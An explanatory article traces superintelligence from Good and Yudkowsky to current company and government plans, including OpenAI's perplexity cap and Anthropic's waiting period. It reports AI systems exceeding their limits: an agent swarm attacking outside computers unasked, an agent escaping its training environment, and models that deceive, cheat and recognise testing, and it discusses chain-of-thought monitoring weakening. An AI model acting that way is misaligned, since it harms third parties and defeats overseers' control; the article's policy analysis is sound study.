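# Superintelligence as a deliberate engineering project: whether to build it, how, and who should lead

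## What superintelligence is and how building it became a stated goal

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mathematicians began to discuss the idea in the 1950s, and for decades it was mainly a subject of speculation and science fiction. Some of the world's largest technology companies now say they are trying to build superintelligence, and governments have begun to plan for it.

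In this definition, the range of abilities matters as much as their level. A chess program beats every grandmaster and a pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, but neither is a superintelligence, because each is useless outside its narrow task. A superintelligence would have to be far better than the best chemists at chemistry, the best lawyers at argument and the best generals at planning a campaign.

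### The other basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means the stage before superintelligence, when AI matches capable people across most cognitive work. An employer could give such a system a bookkeeper's job one week and a paralegal's the next, and it would do both competently. Definitions vary, however. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was partly about AGI, and the two sides described it differently. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) describes a general-purpose system with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human's. OpenAI (2025), in its answer to the suit, describes systems that are generally smarter than humans and outperform them at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's definition is more demanding, and a system that met it would already be some way towards meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.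 A company that says it is building "AGI" and one that says it is building "superintelligence" may therefore be aiming for much the same system.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent deletes the complaints. It has followed the instruction, but the firm wanted satisfied customers. If the system is weak, its supervisors notice and restore the files, but if it is much more capable than they are, they might not notice or might be unable to undo the damage. This concern is almost as old as the idea of superintelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that machines which design better machines could bring either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that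 the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

In recursive self-improvement, the process Good had in mind, AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. For example, a model might write better training software, which its developers could use to train a new model that writes better training software still. The process is "full" when no human takes part. How far it could go depends on how much extra ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If the first round of improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes 20 points, but if each round adds at least as much as the one before, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky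 notes that Good's thesis had received very little formal treatment of this kind.

### What makes something an engineering project

An engineering project is an organised effort with a stated goal, known working principles, a budget, a schedule and someone answerable for the result. A road bridge has all of these. A public authority orders it, engineers calculate the loads from equations they trust before construction starts, a contract fixes the price and opening date, and a named engineer signs the drawings and may lose their licence if the bridge fails.

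Cancer biology, by contrast, is a field of research. Thousands of people work on it and share methods and funders, but nobody is responsible for the overall result or can say when the work will be finished. Rush-hour traffic is an outcome that nobody planned, produced by drivers who are each heading to their own destination.

Work towards superintelligence has something of each. Companies set goals and spend budgets, researchers still argue about the underlying principles, and competition could produce a result at a time no single company chose. The label matters in practice because a government can order the head of a project to meet a standard, pay damages or stop, but has no one to order if nobody is responsible for the outcome.

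### From Good's machine to Meta Superintelligence Labs

In 1951, the British computing pioneer Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He added that even if people could keep it subservient by switching off the power, they should, as a species, feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019).

Good, who had worked as a statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, turned the possibility into a goal. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine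 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition.

Good opened the paper by claiming that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He gave about four of its roughly fifty pages to the value of such machines and most of the rest to meaning, memory and groups of brain cells, because he thought designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. Good (1962) had already argued that there should sooner or later be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

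By the 1990s some writers treated the creation of superhuman intelligence as close. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, and asked whether anyone could avoid such progress or at least guide it. "Singularity" was the common name for this event.

Yudkowsky, an American programmer then about twenty years old, wanted to build superintelligence. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that a "Singularitarian" sees goals where a futurist sees possibilities. On 1 January 2000 he announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document with a target date and an estimate of start-up costs. *The Plan to Singularity* is an early and unusually explicit proposal to build superintelligence on purpose. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in it that he was describing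 how to change the future and had no interest in predicting it.

Yudkowsky's method was a "seed AI", a program at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly. Open-source programmers would write the core architecture. Companies would adopt it to cut the cost of developing software, and the industry around it would pay for further improvements. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would begin with one or two full-time developers, grow to a couple of dozen staff and pay for the final run on rented supercomputers. He set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005, because he expected nanotechnology weapons to threaten human survival and wanted AI to arrive first. He also expected opposition, and advised supporters to prepare to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the regulations if they passed.

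The plan had a goal, a date, an organisation and a cost estimate, but its technical basis was thin. Yudkowsky's best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat whose code was not available to other programmers. The plan also left no one accountable at the critical moment, since the AI was to improve itself until it could decide what to do next. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky marked much of the document as obsolete, partly because he now thought that a private team might succeed with fewer resources.

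His doubts about the goal came later and gradually. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, separated the task of creating a mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world, and proposed design features to make it benevolent. He still meant to build it. Two decades later he had reversed his position. He had once planned to evade regulation, but in a March 2023 essay in *Time* he called on governments to impose an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

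Bostrom's book brought the subject to many more readers. He argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and that people should work on this problem before building one. The Oxford Martin School (2014) announced the book in the language of dangerous engineering, asking whether people could "engineer initial conditions" to make an intelligence explosion survivable, and how humanity might achieve "a controlled detonation".

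According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, he also feared that rival teams would cut safety work to win, and he considered an international project with security so strict that it might be almost isolated from the world. He proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear with the summary, replied that a secretive international effort makes less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog". Progress since then has come in many public steps, which fits Brundage's doubt, although the final steps to superintelligence could still be abrupt.

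Sam Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator (YC), wrote in 2015 that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had read on AI risk. On 25 May that year he sent Musk a short email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. Commentators often cite it as a proposal for a Manhattan Project, the wartime US government programme that built the atomic bomb. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* also describes it that way, and omits the word "anyway" from a sentence it quotes.

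The full message is more tentative. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it, with the same wording as *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He then asked whether "it would be good for YC to start a Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff earned start-up-like pay, and said the project would comply with and support all regulation. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". In its response to the complaint, OpenAI referred the court to the email for its "complete and accurate contents" and denied the rest of that paragraph of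 the complaint.

Altman wrote about AI in general. He did not mention superintelligence or claim that building AI would be good. He argued that nobody could stop AI from being built, so it was better for his own group to build it than for Google to do so. People have used this argument ever since.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among its founders and AGI as its goal. According to the company's own history, which it wrote to win a lawsuit and which therefore calls for some caution, work on the video game Dota persuaded its researchers that a general learning algorithm performed better with more computing power, seemingly without limit. That gave them something like a working principle, but computing power was expensive, and by 2018 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever put the cost of developing AGI at $10 billion.

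The founders found it harder to agree on who would have control. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure under negotiation offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to the email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails. They added that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk left the board in February 2018 and later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had filed too late. The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI kept to its original purpose.

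In 2024 and 2025, a new company and a new division of Meta were named for superintelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company's only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence. On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that he was combining the company's AI work in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, whom he had recruited from the data company Scale AI, would lead it. Gross moved to Meta that summer. Companies had now assigned budgets and executives to building the kind of machine Good had described, though researchers still dispute whether anyone understands the working principles well enough to call the work engineering.

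### Three questions and five positions

Altman's email combines three questions that are easier to judge separately: whether anyone should build superintelligence, how they should build it, and who should lead. The question of how includes technical methods, safety standards, secrecy and speed. The question of who includes ownership, control and who can hold the leader to account.

An answer to one question does not settle the others. Good in 1962 and Yudkowsky in 2000 both wanted superintelligence built, but Good wanted the United Nations in charge and Yudkowsky a small nonprofit. A person can believe that nobody should build superintelligence and still prefer that, if someone does, it be a treaty organisation rather than a single company. Altman's claim that nobody can stop AI does not settle whether to build superintelligence, just as the fact that nobody can stop all burglary is not a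 reason to burgle. His argument is stronger if the first builder can shape what everyone else does afterwards, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Five positions now compete:

- Competing companies should build superintelligence, taking care over safety as they go and working within public rules.
- One state should lead or own the work as a national project.
- Several states should own and govern a single international project together.
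- Nobody should build superintelligence, at least until there is good reason to think that people can keep it safe and the public accepts it.
- Superintelligence is too ill-defined to serve as an engineering goal, and developers should aim at specific, useful systems.

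## The case for letting competing companies build it carefully

The leading AI companies now make a longer version of the argument in Altman's 2015 email. They say that superintelligence would bring very large benefits, and that someone will build it whatever any one company decides. They also argue that how dangerous it is depends on how its builders work, and that competition stops any one of them from gaining all the power. They conclude that careful companies should stay at the front of the field.

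Altman and Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, have made this case most fully. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of both companies published plans that would restrain their own work along with everyone else's.

### The premises

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he counts deaths among the consequences of delay. Altman and Brockman, in *People must remain in control of the future* on OpenAI's website, list scientific discovery, new treatments, new businesses and national defence as benefits. Most of these are benefits of AI in general. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown how many of them require AI far more capable than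 people. OpenAI has proposed a cap on AI's ability, which assumes that people can do without any benefits that require exceeding it, at least for a time.

The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway has a geopolitical form. Amodei (2026) called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wants him to address the two objections separately and say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If a halt is only infeasible, the obvious response is to work on making it feasible, but if it is undesirable even with everyone on board, the case for building has to rest on the benefits and on the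 claim that careful work makes AI safe.

Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on people's choices, and rejects the idea that building it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install. Developers can also affect the risk of losing control of a model by how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he wrote, people can make the risks "very small".

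Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The premise is well supported for those systems but untested for superintelligence, which may be different. A surgeon in 1800 could be as careful as anyone alive and still lose patients to infection, because nobody knew what caused it. If alignment is in a similar state, a careful company will prevent more misuse than a careless one but still be unable to control what it builds.

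Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They want many companies to succeed rather than just one. Amodei is less enthusiastic and warns that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom". Having several competitors spreads power, but it also puts any company that slows down to be careful at a disadvantage, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic both now ask for common rules.

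Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is a "race to the top", in which a careful company changes how its rivals behave. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He concedes that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field.

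There is some evidence that the mechanism works. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI quickly made the same promise. Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully kept it, because the companies also have intellectual property to protect. He also argues that a company that races towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top induces others to join both races, and he thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far too low. Amodei says in a footnote that the method works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for being in the lead. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but we can't tell from it how fast, or how carefully, the others would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

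### Different machines under one name

The companies that make this argument differ in what they are trying to build. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has a safe superintelligence, and its founders say this protects the work from short-term commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic sell each generation of models and use the income to build the next.

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of AI at Microsoft, wrote in November 2025 that his company would pursue a "humanist superintelligence". He described systems kept within limits and aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, rather than an unbounded and highly autonomous machine. A system that is superb only at diagnosis is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg described Meta's goal as "personal superintelligence", which each person would direct towards their own ends.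 He wrote that others in the industry wanted instead to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, set out a three-stage roadmap in September 2025 in which AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. The final stage is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei now wants the law to slow down.

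### From the September pause to the November plans

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

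He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and safety researchers would have learned little from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers now have something to study. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

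Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He said companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation rather than wait for it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that the United States would not lose its lead during a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Governments were less receptive, and President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", as the newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

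Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, after an agent escaped the closed environment where the company was training it. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman has also said OpenAI stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

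In their November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they had decided to pause without knowing whether other companies worked to comparable standards. A company in that position cannot tell whether its caution makes the world safer or lets a less careful company take its place. Their plan is meant to remove that doubt.

### OpenAI's plan: a limit on ability

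Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They also propose that developers be required to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

They apply the limits even to a perfectly aligned system, because something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. A minister with an honest, loyal and much cleverer adviser still signs papers she cannot check. Limiting even aligned systems departs from the older hope that alignment would be enough.

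They favour perplexity as a yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model processes a passage one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is calculated only from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Take a passage of four tokens, and suppose the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256. The passage has four tokens, so the examiner takes the fourth root, which is 1/4, and turns it upside down to get a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing at random among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. In general, for N tokens with probabilities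 p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, also known as cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, the two models in the example score about 1.39 and 0.69.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for the measure just over a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included the company's scores on internal code it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on the logarithmic scale, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. The drop from 0.76 to the middle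 of that range is about as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Pachocki chose perplexity because models eventually saturate ordinary benchmarks as they improve. The ones researchers used for GPT-2 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, while perplexity has kept falling and OpenAI has tracked it throughout. He wants companies to agree on a first perplexity score that none will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

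Altman and Brockman mean that condition when they make monitorability the first test. Researchers now monitor a model largely by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Brockman has said that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Pachocki gives developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a milestone that would allow companies to go further. He expects the current methods to get worse in the 0.70 to 0.68 range and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

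Pachocki acknowledges a serious weakness in using perplexity as a limit, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points to OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have captured very little of that progress. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is highly useful. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, thought it was a much better basis for pacing than raw computing power, since companies keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

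Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which train and test on different data and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Google DeepMind researchers added that a low score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare but believes companies could find transferable measures if they were open with each other. The harder problem is that perplexity compares a model with a body of text, so even with such measures, someone would have to work out what score corresponds to being, say, twice as capable as people, and nobody has a method for that.

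Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman's plan also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where it floated a limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year and expected that the world would eventually need an international authority able to inspect systems and require audits. Altman replied, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that the new plan is "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot". That is reasonable for a first proposal, but until someone sets a specific limit and appoints an inspector, each company can decide for itself that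 it has not reached the limit.

### Anthropic's plan: a limit on speed

Amodei's second essay is an outline for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles, which Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, and the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), both summarise:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
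- A government agency or a licensed outside body would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in some banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
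- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given capability threshold without safety and security to match.

Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but the waiting period is new. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified agency lengthen it. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he wrote is not yet possible for AI but may be in the near future.

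The rule would limit how many times a year AI can improve AI. If each model has to wait 90 days before it helps develop the next, there can be at most four successive improvements a year, however fast the machines work. A 60-day wait would allow six. People could use the wait to study each model before putting it to work on its successor.

The two companies' plans would treat the same model differently. Suppose the industry had set its first limit at 0.70, and on 1 February a developer could finish training a model that would score 0.69. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer should not cross the limit until monitoring had improved enough. Under Amodei's waiting period alone, the developer could train the model and use it for medicine or security, but could not use it to improve the next model before early April. His fifth principle could also stop the training if the authorities found the safeguards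 inadequate.

Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of these rules to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research is still allowed. Amodei calls this an experiment and has said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

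The company also delayed the start of its next pretraining run, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve alignment. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if the work is not good enough by January. Mynavi News adds that small-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens already transferred. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

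In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He reasoned that if Anthropic will be unable to stop its own AI after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 extra days.

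This calculation favors Anthropic by assuming that no progress happens during the waits, when staff can still use older models. It also counts only the days the delay adds, whereas Amodei wants people to use that time to learn something about each model. A discovery that led the company to hold a model back would matter far more than a two-week delay, but two weeks is very little time to make one.

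Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if his competitors have to as well. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever their competitors do. Amodei considers even six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether that is a good reply depends on how valuable Anthropic's influence on its rivals is, and therefore on the race to the top.

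A company's claim to have slowed down is also hard for outsiders to verify. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Denis Stetskov, who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches, observed that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training start. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November. Stetskov does believe that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said significantly reduced its lead. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, answered this kind of criticism by telling CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Embedded evaluators with full access could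 settle the factual part of the dispute.

### Who writes the rules

Other critics think the companies are asking for rules that suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. But a rule can protect a company even if its leaders are sincere. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made that argument about Amodei's November plan, as the partisan site Freedom Bunker recounts in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He said that companies that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else, and that Amodei had given no thought to how to keep the regulators honest.

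The details of Amodei's plan partly undercut this. It exempts companies far from the frontier, so the rules would apply to a new entrant only after it had become a serious rival. He also wants to let states add stricter rules to federal law, and to keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they complied with AI regulations. A company seeking protection would not obviously ask for either. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, since it would gain the most from putting its new model to work immediately, so Anthropic stands to benefit if it is behind. Le Pogam has a point that regulators' power to block models needs its own checks, and a "clear procedure" is only a first step toward them.

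OpenAI is more open to criticism here. In June 2026 it published a framework for regulating frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology found in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI had specified preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and independent assessors that the rest of the framework depended on. If Congress enacted preemption before settling those details, companies would be free of state rules before the federal ones could have much effect.

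One critic of this argument, Alexandr Wang, leads superintelligence work at Meta, one of the competing companies. In November 2026 he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of AI that improved itself without constraint. According to Common Dreams, he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only open question is how to develop it safely. He wrote that a good future was possible but probably required the whole industry to act in ways "meaningfully different" from the "default path".

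Wang was questioning the premise that someone will build superintelligence anyway, and his own employer's strategy partly depends on that premise. He did not say that Meta would slow down. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but criticised it for offering no alternative. His own proposal was to stop training new frontier models immediately, negotiate with China to make the halt international, and let democratic government set the agenda instead of the industry.

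## The case for a national project

Supporters of a national project share Fithian's distrust of the companies, but they want the government to take charge so that the United States builds superintelligence first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job as a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America’s Superintelligence Project* that OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he criticised its security in an internal memo.

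### The security argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, because it could bring superhuman hacking, new biological weapons and drone swarms able to destroy nuclear forces in a first strike. A lead of a few months might then decide a war.

Aschenbrenner considers security almost enough on its own to require a government project. A spy who copies a model's weights has the working model, not just its design. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't stop a Chinese intelligence service that has made stealing those weights its top priority. Protecting them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms sealed against eavesdropping, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres, and only a government can provide some of this.

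Aschenbrenner has two further reasons for a national project. First, if superintelligence is at first the most powerful weapon in existence, a chief executive who controls it could overthrow the government. To prevent that, he would rather rely on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders than on a company's board. Second, he shares Amodei's worry that competition will push companies to cut corners on safety.

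Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could handle a fast-moving crisis. Suppose alignment tests on a new model are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help to explain them, but that same week intelligence officers report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Amodei's proposed law would set a waiting period in advance. Aschenbrenner wants a chain of command that can weigh the two dangers as they arise, though he isn't confident that a government would do it well.

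These steps support different conclusions. The risk of theft is a reason for the state to guard the laboratories, which it can do without deciding what they build. For example, private companies run most American nuclear power stations under federal security rules. The case for putting the state in command depends much more on the military premise, which concerns a machine that nobody has built. State custody also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, the government's own weapons laboratory.

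### What a project would need

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating, so that manufacturers would fill those orders first. The proposal was for AGI, not superintelligence, and the government would have paid the companies rather than taken them over.

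By then Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, were studying how a superintelligence project might work. They published their report in April 2025, after a year's work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers, and toured data centres with former special forces soldiers to look for weaknesses.

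Harris and Harris concluded that existing data centres are unsuitable. Many of the components come from China, which could have tampered with them, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. They therefore want a new data centre of around a gigawatt, designed from the start to be secure. They also want the project tied to operations that disrupt similar efforts by adversaries, which raises the question of how the adversaries would respond.

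Staffing would be harder still. According to Harris and Harris, a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese government uses family and financial ties to recruit sources, including US citizens. A project that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of the people it needed.

The authors describe how the United States could lose its lead at the last minute. An American company comes close to superintelligence, China notices and copies what it needs, Chinese agents quietly sabotage the company's remaining work, and a Chinese firm builds superintelligence first. The authors think the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories. They also think China's government may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than the US government does, because American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies.

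Their evidence is uneven. They state that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated, and that insiders told them states regularly steal model weights. The public cases they list are less dramatic: a Google engineer who took trade secrets, hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key. Those cases show that China tries to steal from American technology companies and sometimes succeeds, but none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model. The more serious claims come from anonymous interviews, and parts of the report are blacked out, so outsiders can't check those claims.

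One of their interviewees, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed instead that the company understood the spying risk and had decided to accept it, because weak security would bring at most a light penalty while falling behind would mean losing the race. If he is right, heavy penalties for poor security might fix much of the problem without a national project.

Harris and Harris also admit that superintelligence may be impossible to control. They want the project to produce AI-powered tools for denying capabilities to adversaries, but point out that such tools are useless if they carry out their orders in unpredictable and destructive ways. The security argument therefore depends on solving alignment.

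### Public ownership on democratic grounds

Other people want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with rivalry with China. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in AI companies, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in October 2026. The democratic argument is that if a handful of companies are going to change how everyone works and lives, everyone should have a share of the profits and a say in the decisions.

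Owning half of an AI company would give the government a more reliable claim on profits than control over decisions. If the company paid out $10 billion in profits, the public would receive $5 billion. With ordinary voting shares, the government could block any decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. It would also have a financial interest in speed, because each month's delay in releasing a profitable model would cost the Treasury money as well as the private owners. A government that wanted to slow development might find it easier to do so as a regulator than as a shareholder.

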